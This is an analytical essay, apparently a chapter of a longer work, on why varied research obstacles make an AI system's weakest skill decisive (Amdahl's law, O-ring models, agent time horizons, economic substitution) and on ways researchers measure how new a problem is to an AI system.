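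Practice at combining skills also helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on problems made by joining two existing ones, so that the answer to one is used in the other. On problems made from three parts, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 69.39% after this training, compared with 40.27% after training on ordinary problems. A model with 30 billion weights improved from 58.49% to 78.38%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar structures, but the models remained weak on one lopsided structure, even when it had no more levels of calculation than structures they could handle. Training thus seems to improve the ability to combine skills, though unevenly, and the model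 in *OMEGA* had no practice at it.

Changing to a new kind of strategy has proved harder. The bouncing-ball model stayed near zero on cases with qualitatively different motion, such as a ball that repeats its path perfectly, just as the *OMEGA* model did on transformative mathematics. A model may even stop using a good strategy it already has. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model the code of a function and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce it. The model learned to reason backwards through the code and reached about 90% accuracy on new functions of the same kind. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the researchers asked for more answers per problem, but fell to 6% when they used functions whose outputs differed in length from their inputs. In most of its failures, the model stopped reasoning backwards and guessed whole inputs until it ran out of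 space.

Pang and Wang largely restored the better strategy by changing half of the practice problems to functions with only one possible input for each output, which reward careful backward reasoning. These functions resembled the difficult test cases less than the original problems did, yet on the difficult cases the model used the better strategy almost twice as often and became much more accurate. Its results on familiar problems hardly changed.

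Barnett and Gillen argue that a system which has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of a goal can probably overcome another "in roughly the same reference class". But the functions that Pang and Wang's model failed on had the same instructions and format as the ones it had mastered, and most people would have put them in the same class. Past success therefore supports predictions only about obstacles that are similar for the system, and people cannot reliably judge that similarity from how the obstacles look to them.

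## Why varied obstacles make the weakest skill decisive

A system that easily overcomes nine kinds of obstacle may fail at a tenth, and a diverse project will eventually require the skill it lacks. Barnett and Gillen argue that complex tasks contain many bottlenecks, and that once one is removed, the next limits progress. They don't rule out smaller speed-ups, but they conclude that dramatically speeding up a very diverse task requires a system able to deal with "approximately every type of bottleneck that comes up".

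A missing skill delays a project if somebody else can do the work, and causes it to fail if nobody can.

### How one slow skill limits speed

The arithmetic of lost time comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that adding processors would speed up computers less than people hoped, because parts of a program have to run in sequence. If a share *F* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

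$$S = \frac{1}{(1-F) + F/k}$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real programs of the time were inherently sequential. He thought programmers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, so he put the maximum speed-up at five to seven times, no matter how many processors a computer had.

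The same formula applies to a research project. Suppose a project uses ten skills that each take the same amount of time. If one skill becomes instant, the project runs about 1.1 times as fast. It runs twice as fast if five become instant, five times as fast if eight do, and only ten times as fast if nine do. The tenth skill then takes up all the remaining time. Doubling its speed now makes the project twice as fast, when it would have made the original project only about 5% faster.

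Barnett and Gillen's standard for powerful AI, a thirtyfold speed-up, leaves at most 3.3% of the original time. A three-year project would have to finish in about five weeks. If 100 skills took up equal shares of the original time, no more than three could stay at human speed, and the other 97 would then have to become about 290 times faster.

Barnett and Gillen infer that a system which speeds up research thirtyfold does 97% of the work and can very likely do effectively all of it. The 97% figure follows from the arithmetic, but the second claim needs a further assumption, because the remaining 3% of working time could require a skill the system lacks, such as the judgement of the people who direct a large project. A thirtyfold speed-up is good evidence of breadth, but the system could still have a serious gap in a skill that takes little time.

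Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of each kind of work stays fixed, but speed in one skill can reduce the work left for another. For example, a chemist with instant calculations might screen a million compounds on a computer and then need fewer laboratory tests. How far this helps depends on the field. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that almost every stage of software development is digital, so an AI system can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times, whereas drugs and chips need physical tests. Faster work can also create new bottlenecks. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution*, describes how this can happen when AI moves all of a researcher's project ideas forward by one step.

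### How one weak skill limits success

Suppose a project contains 20 obstacles, the system must overcome all of them, and its chances at each are independent. If it overcomes each one 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing the project. At 99% each, that chance rises to 82%.

When an AI's skills are unequal, the weakest one limits its success the most. If it has a 99% chance of clearing each of nineteen obstacles and a 50% chance of clearing the twentieth, the project succeeds 41% of the time. Perfecting the nineteen strong skills would raise this only to 50%, while bringing the weak one up to 99% would raise it to 82%.

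Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic theory on this kind of multiplication. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, the expected value of a product is proportional to

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

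where each *q* is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after a worker has done one of the *n* tasks. A *q* of 0.95 can mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty, or that every product loses 5% of its value. Extra workers cannot make up for poor ones, just as two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

Kremer's model also implies that skills raise each other's value. In the project with 20 obstacles, improving one skill from 50% to 99% adds about 40 percentage points to the chance of success if the other skills are at 99%, but only 18 points if they are at 95%. Kremer concludes that firms with good workers in most positions will bid the most for a good worker in the last one. By the same reasoning, the better an AI system becomes at most research skills, the more its developers gain by improving its worst one.

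Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the multiplication to AI agents. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of a task by the time people need for it. The length at which an agent succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. In Ord's model, the agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of the task, counted in human working time, so its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

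$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about 25%, and Ord considers the difference from the prediction to be within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

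People did better on long tasks than this model predicts. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, so they should have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the data also mix people of different abilities, which alone could produce the same pattern.

### When the chances are not independent

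Multiplying the chances is correct only if success at one obstacle does not change the chance of success at the next. Suppose all 20 obstacles require the same skill, and there is a 95% chance that the system has it. If it does, it overcomes every obstacle, so the project's chance of success is 95%. If each obstacle requires a different skill, and the system has a separate 95% chance of having each one, the project's chance of success falls to 36%. A more diverse project can therefore be much riskier than a uniform one of the same length, because the system has more chances to lack a skill it needs.

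A similar effect complicates the evidence on AI agents. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy for an agent, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The two-hour rate is higher than the 25% obtained by squaring the one-hour rate, even though Ord's model is exactly right for each task.

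In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which one can write as

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model, and a lower *k* makes success fall more slowly on long tasks. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, the original model predicts a success rate of 0.4%, while Hamilton's estimates imply 9% for an agent and 22% for people. On tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, his estimates imply lower success than the original model does. The data hardly constrain the figures for high reliability, because another curve that fits slightly better makes the 99% horizon about 20 times longer.

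Ord took the lower values of *k* to mean that an agent's risk of failure declines as it works through a task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk stays constant or rises within every task.

Zhao also tested whether the chance of success at a given step depends on the length of the whole task. The models worked through a chain of sums, multiplying each result by a number from one list and adding a number from another. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters attempted 100 chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored about 32 percentage points lower on 48 steps when they began a 96-step task than when they were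 the whole task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect.

The size of the effect may not carry over to research or to the best current systems, but the experiments cast doubt on predicting success at a large project by testing a system on each part separately and multiplying the results.

### Retries and error correction

A failed attempt need not end the project. A system that overcomes each of 20 obstacles 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing the project without retries. If it can retry once after each failure, its chance of overcoming each obstacle rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing the project rises to 95%. These figures assume that the system notices every failure, that failures do no lasting damage, and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the system notices only 80% of its failures,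 its chance of completing the project is 79%.

Retries help much less when a skill is missing. Suppose the system with nineteen skills at 99% and one at 50% again gets one retry per obstacle. If its failures in the weakest skill are random slips, the project's chance of success rises from 41% to 75%. If they occur because half of such obstacles require something the system does not know, the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first, and the chance rises only to 50%. Because error correction removes random mistakes but not systematic gaps, the weakest skill accounts for more of the remaining failures.

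Noticing a failure is also a skill, and some failures are harder to notice than others. A programmer can run a test in seconds, while a drug company may learn only after years of trials that it chose the wrong target. Kremer examined production in stages, where workers can detect a mistake and stop before wasting more effort on a defective product. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. Late mistakes destroy the most work, so Kremer's model puts the most skilled workers at the end. In research, an early mistake can waste just as much work if nobody notices it until the end.

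### Weak links in economic models

Amdahl's law assumes that more work of one kind cannot make up for a shortage of another. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far such substitution is possible. When σ is zero, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. When σ is between zero and one, more of one input can partly make up for less of another, but every input remains essential. Economists call the scarce inputs weak links.

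Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the amount of all other work stayed the same. If those tasks initially account for a share *s* of costs, output grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add about 2% to output if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. Even infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would multiply output by only about 3.6.

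Jones and Tonetti also have historical evidence that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well machines do any one of them. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines had improved at their actual rate. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed σ, and falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. It also depends on a chatbot's answers about which tasks firms automated and when, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

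Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, modelled research itself. His results are more favourable to partial automation because laboratories can move their budgets to the tasks machines cannot do. Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks at practically no cost. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the whole budget goes to the remaining tenth, and progress is ten times faster than with people alone, as in Amdahl's law. But if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the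 same formula gives a hundredfold speed-up, because abundant machine work partly makes up for scarce human work. A thirtyfold speed-up would then be possible even if people still did 18% of the tasks.

This weakens the inference that a system which speeds up research thirtyfold must be able to do nearly every kind of research work. That inference holds only where different kinds of research work are poor substitutes for each other. Benjamin Jones treats the strength of bottlenecks as a quantity to measure in each field. His model does support another of Barnett and Gillen's claims, that improving a system at tasks it already does brings diminishing returns. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up its research by about 0.2%. As the machines improve, their share of spending shrinks, and it grows again only when they take on more kinds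 of task.

### Dividing the work among specialists and people

This arithmetic applies even if the skills belong to different systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task, which together could do whatever people might want from a single general system. The collection would include services that develop new ones. On this view, researchers could send protein structures to one system and proofs to another, and a gap in either system's skills would matter little.

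People can also fill the gaps, and automation may make them better at it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, as in Kremer's theory. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others. A biologist who no longer writes code or drafts grant reports can design experiments more carefully, and good experiments are worth more when the code is reliable. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can even raise workers' income, because it increases the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks.

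The main drawback of this arrangement is the coordination it requires. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat a job as a sequence of steps and weigh the gains from specialisation against the effort of handing work over. An AI system can do several neighbouring steps as one chain with no handovers, so giving it a step may be worthwhile even if a person would do that step better. Consistent with this, they found that AI did less of a job when the steps it could do were scattered, and that it was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. In a diverse project, the steps that suit any one specialist are likely to be scattered.

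At thirty times human speed, handovers to people take up a large share of the available time, for the same reason that human-directed learning does. Three years of full-time work, about 6,000 hours, would have to be done in 200 hours, and 200 one-hour handovers would use up all of that time. Specialised AI systems can exchange information much faster, but something still has to divide the project into parts, judge the results and change the plan when a discovery makes it obsolete.

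The coordinator also has to notice which skill is missing, because a specialist may be able to report that it has failed but not know what would help. Stanislaw Ulam thought of the Monte Carlo method while trying to work out his chances of winning at solitaire, and then realised that it could be used to study neutrons. A manager assigning calculations at Los Alamos would have had no reason to consult an expert on card games. Barnett and Gillen point out that some skills look useful only in hindsight, and this applies to any coordinator, human or machine.

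Drexler's services for developing new services are a partial answer, since they could build a specialist once somebody had identified the gap. But a collection of services that finds its own gaps, fills them and assigns the work would have the breadth that the bottleneck argument requires. That argument is about what the whole collection can do, so it applies equally to one program and to a thousand. The number of programs matters more for Barnett and Gillen's later claims about danger, because specialists with bounded tasks need not pursue the outcome of the whole project, though the coordinator might have to.

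Teams of AI agents blur the distinction further, because developers can build a team from copies of a single language model with different instructions. The copies can divide up the work, but they have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a second copy may be little help with an obstacle the first couldn't overcome.

The case for specialized AI systems is strongest when people know the bottleneck in advance and can state it precisely. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, removed such a bottleneck for many biologists, though it could not do the rest of their work. The case is also strong when the goal is modest, since doubling a project's speed requires removing only half of its working time. Some delays limit specialized and general systems alike. If growing cell cultures takes up a tenth of a project's time and the cells can't be grown faster, no system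 can make the project more than ten times faster unless it finds an experiment that doesn't need them.

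## Measuring how new a problem is to an AI system

Barnett and Gillen's scale for the novelty of obstacles is only intuitive. Other researchers have quantified novelty by measuring how much information a solution adds to what a system has learned, how far a problem is from earlier text, how badly an observer predicts it, and how unusual experts think it is. A problem can score high on one of these measures and close to zero on another.

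### New information in the solution

The most exact definition concerns the programs that solve a task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, imagines two of them. The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on everything the system practised. The test solution is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill on the test. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the test solution that the training solution does not supply:

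$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

H(Sol) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the test solution, the quantity that Legg and Hutter write as K. The top line is the length of the description that someone would still need if they already had the training solution. If the test solution takes 1,000 bits to describe and 200 of them are new, the difficulty is 200/1,000, or 0.2. At 0, the training solution passes the test as it stands. Near 1, it is almost no help. (Chollet's accompanying text describes the score as the part that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the part it leaves unexplained.)

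Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. In the training data, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule fails on the test point −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. The shortest rule leaves out information that the test requires because that information isn't needed to fit the training data. A program that must also handle uncertain future cases therefore has to be longer than one that only fits past data.

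This score depends only on the practice material and the test. A system whose developers had built in the answers would therefore face the same difficulty as one that started with nothing. Chollet's developer-aware version corrects this by adding the system's initial state, IS, to what is given:

$$GD_{IS} = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS)}{H(Sol)}$$

If the system already contains 150 of the 200 new bits, only 50 remain and the difficulty falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The same test can therefore be four times as difficult for one system as for another. When a language model encounters an obstacle during a project, its initial state includes everything it learned from its training text.

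Chollet builds his definition of intelligence on this version. He argues that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" any amount of it with built-in knowledge or training data. What counts is how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. For each task, he multiplies the value of the skill by

$$\frac{GD_{IS}}{P + E}$$

and averages the results over tasks and over the courses of training that might lead to the skill. P, for priors, is the share of the solution's information that the system had at the start. E, for experience, is the relevant new information that it received in training, on the same scale. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.2. If P + E comes to 1 for a quick learner and 2 for a slow one that needed its lessons repeated, the quick learner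 scores 0.2 and the slow one 0.1. An engine that arrived with perfect chess already installed would score nothing for chess, because it would have nothing left to generalise. Legg and Hutter's formula cannot make that distinction.

Nobody can compute generalisation difficulty exactly, and the same is true of Legg and Hutter's measure. To prove that a program is the shortest one for a job, one has to rule out every shorter program, but no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever stop and print the right answer. Chollet accepts this limitation and calls for a "computable approximation". A file compressor can provide an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, but the ratio of two upper limits may be too high or too low. Chollet's practical answer was ARC, a set of handmade puzzles that neither a system nor its developers should have seen before.

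The formula requires the solution, so nobody can use it to score a research obstacle that is still unsolved. The number of missing bits is also a poor guide to how hard they are to find. The substitution *x* = *t* − 2/*t*, which is used to solve the fifth-degree equation in *OMEGA*, takes only a few symbols to write but is hard to think of. A list of 500 suppliers' telephone numbers takes thousands of bits, but anyone with a directory can produce it.

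### Distance from earlier text

A cruder approach works with the wording of a problem and needs no solution. Researchers count how many of the problem's short word sequences also occur in the training text, and treat the remainder as new. Consider this question:

*How many ways can ten people sit around a round table?*

It has eleven words and so nine sequences of three words ("how many ways", "many ways can" and so on). If the training text contains the same question, the overlap is 9/9 and the novelty score is 0. Now compare a reworded version with the original:

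*In how many distinct orders can ten guests be seated at a circular table?*

This version has twelve three-word sequences, none of which occurs in the original, so its novelty score relative to that sentence is 1. But the method is unchanged, and so is the answer of 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 arrangements, if rotating the whole table makes no difference. Now suppose the ten people are five couples, and someone keeps the original wording but adds "so that no couple sits together". Six of the fifteen sequences are new, so the score is only 0.4, but the solver needs a further technique to subtract the arrangements that break the rule without subtracting any of them twice. The measure therefore wrongly ranks the rewording as newer than the change that requires a further technique.

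Embeddings cope better with synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fu and Ding (2026), in *Embedding or bridging?*, used embeddings to score the research problems in about 489,000 papers that apply AI to science. A language model first extracted each paper's main research task. In a check of 100 papers, 93 of these descriptions captured the problem accurately. Fu and Ding then found the 20 most similar papers that had appeared in the same broad field during the previous five years, and calculated

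$$N = 1 - \frac{1}{20} \sum_{j=1}^{20} \cos(x, y_j)$$

where *x* is the embedding of the task and each *y* is the embedding of one earlier paper's title and abstract. Suppose that ten of a paper's neighbours have a similarity of 0.90 and the other ten 0.80. The mean is 0.85 and the novelty score is 0.15. If the similarities are 0.70 and 0.50 instead, the mean is 0.60 and the score is 0.40. The scores are useful mainly for ranking, since a different embedding model would give different values.

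Fu and Ding also give a reason to measure novelty and diversity separately. They scored how widely each paper's references ranged, and compared teams that joined different kinds of unit, such as a biology department and an AI laboratory, with teams from ordinary science units. The mixed teams' references ranged more widely, by 0.115 to 0.197 standard deviations depending on the type of team. Drawing on more kinds of knowledge was associated with new ways of working, but the novelty of the problems differed by at most 0.011 standard deviations between mixed and ordinary teams.

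Their score measures distance from recent papers as a proxy for distance from what an AI system knows. A problem that chemists last discussed in 1975 can score high even if a language model's training data covers it thoroughly. An old problem that is solved by a new method scores low, because the calculation does not include the method. Rewording is still a difficulty, because it can move the embedding a long way. For example, an engineer who asks in how many orders ten machines can stand around a loop conveyor is asking the round-table question in factory vocabulary.

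A novelty score also depends on whether it uses the distance from the nearest earlier attempt or the mean distance from all of them. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied AI agents that made repeated attempts at machine-learning competitions, and tried several ways to score how much each attempt differed from the agent's earlier ones. Suppose an agent has made four unrelated attempts, and its fifth is nearly a copy of the first, with similarities to the four of 0.95, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The distance from the nearest attempt is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which correctly marks the fifth as a repeat. The mean distance from all four is 0.61, which makes it look original. The mean overstates a repeat's novelty more when the agent's earlier attempts are more varied.

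Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, propose building whole tests on the nearest-neighbour idea. In conventional machine learning, researchers draw training and test examples from the same source, so many test examples closely resemble something in training. Sculley and colleagues would instead imagine a small ring around every training example and admit only test problems that fall outside all the rings. They leave open how to measure similarity and how large the rings should be, and these choices determine whether a reworded seating problem counts as new.

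### Unpredictability to an observer who learns

Text distance takes no account of what the reader can learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define novelty through an observer who watches a series of items, such as designs, proofs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The series is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later item *T′* with

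$$E[\ell(t, T')] > E[\ell(t, T)]$$

In other words, if the observer stopped learning at any point, something harder to predict would always lie further ahead. But random noise is hard to predict too, so Hughes and colleagues add a condition that they call learnability. For every item *T* and any two earlier points *t* < *t′*,

$$E[\ell(t', T)] < E[\ell(t, T)]$$

so that seeing more of the series always makes a given item easier to predict. They call a series that meets both conditions open-ended.

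Suppose a student reads a sequence of increasingly advanced mathematics articles. After ten articles, the student's expected error is 3 for the 20th and 6 for the 40th, which fits the condition for novelty. After thirty, the expected error for the 40th falls to 2, which fits the condition for learnability.

A television that shows random dots fails the test of novelty. The viewer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that no future picture is harder to predict than the present one. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, each switch may surprise the viewer, but the series is not learnable because the earlier channels do not help the viewer predict the next one.

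Measured novelty also depends on the observer. In one of Hughes and colleagues' illustrations, a machine produces a series of aircraft designs. A mouse might find them all novel but can learn nothing from them, while an engineering student finds them novel and learns from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft understands every design and finds none of them new. The observer's memory matters too, because a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, however many articles came before it. Novelty can also change over time. Human observers of AdA, an agent that trains on billions of variants of simulated 3D tasks, would see new abilities appear for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

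The definition fits the claim that novelty is relative to a system, because the AI system can be the observer. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and researchers can convert that probability into bits of surprise. Text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. The calculation requires access to the model's probabilities but not to its training data, which is a considerable advantage.

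Bhushan and colleagues considered this measure, known as surprisal, but rejected it for their agents because an agent can lose the record of what it has tried when its context fills up. If it tried an approach at its second step, lost the record, and returned to the approach at its sixth, the approach would be surprising again. This makes surprisal misleading as a measure of how many different things the agent has tried. It may still suit other questions, since an agent that has lost a method may have to work it out again.

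A more serious limitation is that predicting a problem differs from solving it. A cancer specialist can predict that the next patient's tumour will become resistant to a drug without knowing how to prevent it. Conversely, no one can predict a random twelve-digit serial number, but anyone can copy it down. To measure an obstacle's novelty in Barnett and Gillen's sense, the observer would have to predict the steps that overcome it, and someone would already have to know those steps to score the prediction. The two conditions also apply to a long series, so they cannot show whether a single surprising item is an advance or noise.

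### Ratings by people and by models

The main argument for using human judgement is that an expert can recognise a reworded problem at a glance. To make such judgements consistent, researchers write a rubric that describes each level of a scale and gives examples. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 such scales for rating test questions. One is for atypicality, meaning how unlikely a task is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests.

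| Level | Familiarity of the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact question appears in many places | Adding 2 and 2 |
| 1 | Very common task, and the exact question is probably widespread | The derivative of sin *x* |
| 2 | Moderately common task with a varied question | Adding two five-digit numbers |
| 3 | Somewhat common task with a rare question | Adding a 16-digit and a 17-digit number |
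| 4 | Infrequent question, or one in an unusual form | Working out which of five people are liars from what they say about each other |
| 5+ | No close counterpart in the usual sources | Designing 20 Formula 1 circuits that obey the regulations and look like constellations |

Zhou and colleagues introduced the scale because a system may answer a question from memory, which makes it look more capable than it is. Their instructions also put any task found in a standard test or benchmark below level 5, however elaborate it is. Five people tried out the rubrics and then agreed on a common rating for each sample question. The language model GPT-4o rated the same questions, and its agreement with the common ratings averaged 0.86 across the 18 scales, with 1 being perfect agreement. It then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, far more than people could have rated at a reasonable cost.

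The scale deliberately leaves out difficulty. A mathematical olympiad problem and the sum of two five-digit numbers are both at level 2. The sums at levels 2 and 3 differ in rarity, but the same school method solves both. Even the constellation circuits at the top of the scale might require only familiar skills in an unfamiliar combination. A high rating is therefore evidence that a system cannot have memorised the answer, but not that it has to find a new kind of strategy. The raters also judge what is common in public sources, so a question gets the same rating for every system, whatever data each was trained on.

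Other rubrics focus on the method. Bhushan and colleagues asked three people with machine learning experience to rate 300 attempts by comparing each with the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. The ratings run from 0 for a routine change, such as adjusting how fast a model learns, to 4 for rethinking the problem altogether. Switching from training one model to combining several gets a 2. The raters' agreement was 0.724 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People can therefore apply such a rubric fairly consistently, though far from perfectly.

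The researchers then compared several automatic scores with the human ratings. The figures are rank correlations, which are 1 if two methods put the attempts in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and negative if they tend to be opposite.

| Automatic score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 applying the same rubric | 0.732 |
| Distance from the nearest earlier attempt | 0.637 |
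| Distance from the average of earlier attempts | 0.589 |
| Share of concepts that are new | 0.508 |
| Mean distance from all earlier attempts | 0.503 |
| Cost of adding the attempt to a network of similar ones | −0.329 |

The share of new concepts is simple to calculate. If a small model lists four concepts in an attempt and only one has not come up before, the score is 1/4. Listing the concepts is harder, because the model may give the same idea different names. The network score came out negative because it rose with the number of earlier attempts that the new one resembled, which is nearly the opposite of novelty.

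GPT-5 did best, and Bhushan and colleagues found no sign that its judgments favored longer attempts or its own work. But its advantage over the nearest-attempt distance was moderate and depended on the strength of the model. A smaller judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored only 0.544, lower than the nearest-attempt distance. GPT-5 was also much more expensive because it had to process all the earlier attempts each time.

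These ratings measure how new an idea is to the agent within one run, so a textbook idea can score high the first time the agent uses it. Bhushan and colleagues therefore also compared the agents' work with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions per competition. Because judging every pair was impractical and embeddings alone might mistake a superficial difference for a new method, they used embeddings to find the most similar human solutions and had GPT-5 rate novelty from 0 to 4. An agent running on GPT-5 averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for human gold-medal solutions, but only about 21% of its runs performed well enough for any medal.

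As a control, the researchers scored competent solutions to one competition as if they were entries in a different one, for instance by comparing work on text with human solutions for images. The misplaced solutions averaged 2.39, higher than any agent working on its actual task. The researchers concluded that the agents were not just drifting away from human methods at random. The control also shows that an irrelevant solution can easily get a high novelty score, so such a score means little without separate evidence that the solution works.

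Rating different kinds of novelty separately can reveal weaknesses that a single total would hide. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates research proposals from 1 to 5 on the novelty of the problem, the method, the setting and the insight. Its rubric gives no credit for renaming a known method or merely swapping one dataset for another. None of the eight proposal-writing agent systems tested averaged more than 1.87 for the novelty of the setting, although the best system averaged 4.31 across all twelve of the benchmark's ratings.

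To check their AI judge, they compared its ratings of 600 conference papers with scores based on human reviewers' comments. For problems and methods, the judge was within one point of those scores on 94% to 97% of the papers but matched them exactly on only about 43% to 58%. The higher figures are weak evidence of accuracy because the average scores were close to 3, and a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4. The comparison was also not fully independent of the judge, because the reviewers had not scored novelty themselves and the same AI model had turned their comments into scores.

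### Secret training data and fading novelty

Most of these measures require knowing what a system has already encountered, and outsiders seldom do. Companies often keep their training data secret, and even open collections can be hard to trace. Sculley and colleagues cite Nectar, a public dataset that takes its questions from at least six other collections and its answers mainly from several language models. They worked at Kaggle, which runs many machine-learning competitions, and they report that every major language model they tested had detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets. If a model does well on such a test, or on a professional examination, researchers cannot tell from its score whether it has the skill or has seen the questions. They call the presence of test material in training data contamination.

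Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. Even partial information about a test can give some participants an advantage. In a Kaggle competition on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found and used a research paper that included summary statistics and a graph of the test data. Under the recommended rule, other researchers can't repeat a test with the same problems. Sculley and colleagues accept this and prefer to repeat the procedure with new ones. They argue that competitions are the best source of new problems. That conclusion suits their employer, but their argument about leaks does not depend on it.

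A model cannot have memorised a problem that first appeared after its developer finished collecting training data. Bhushan and colleagues suggest repeating their study with competitions that postdate the training data, because their agents may have read some of the human solutions during training. But a recent date doesn't guarantee that a problem requires a new method. If someone published the question about machines around a loop conveyor tomorrow, every present-day model would already have the means to answer it.

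A problem also becomes less new as later systems train on published text, but publishing a question has a different effect from publishing its solution. The training data of models trained since 2025 may include the constellation circuits task, because Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues printed it in their rubric, but that page contains no finished circuits to copy. Curing cancer is an even clearer example. Millions of pages discuss the problem, so text overlap would make it look very familiar, and an observer could easily predict that researchers will raise it again. The problem is still new because solving it requires steps that nobody has written down.

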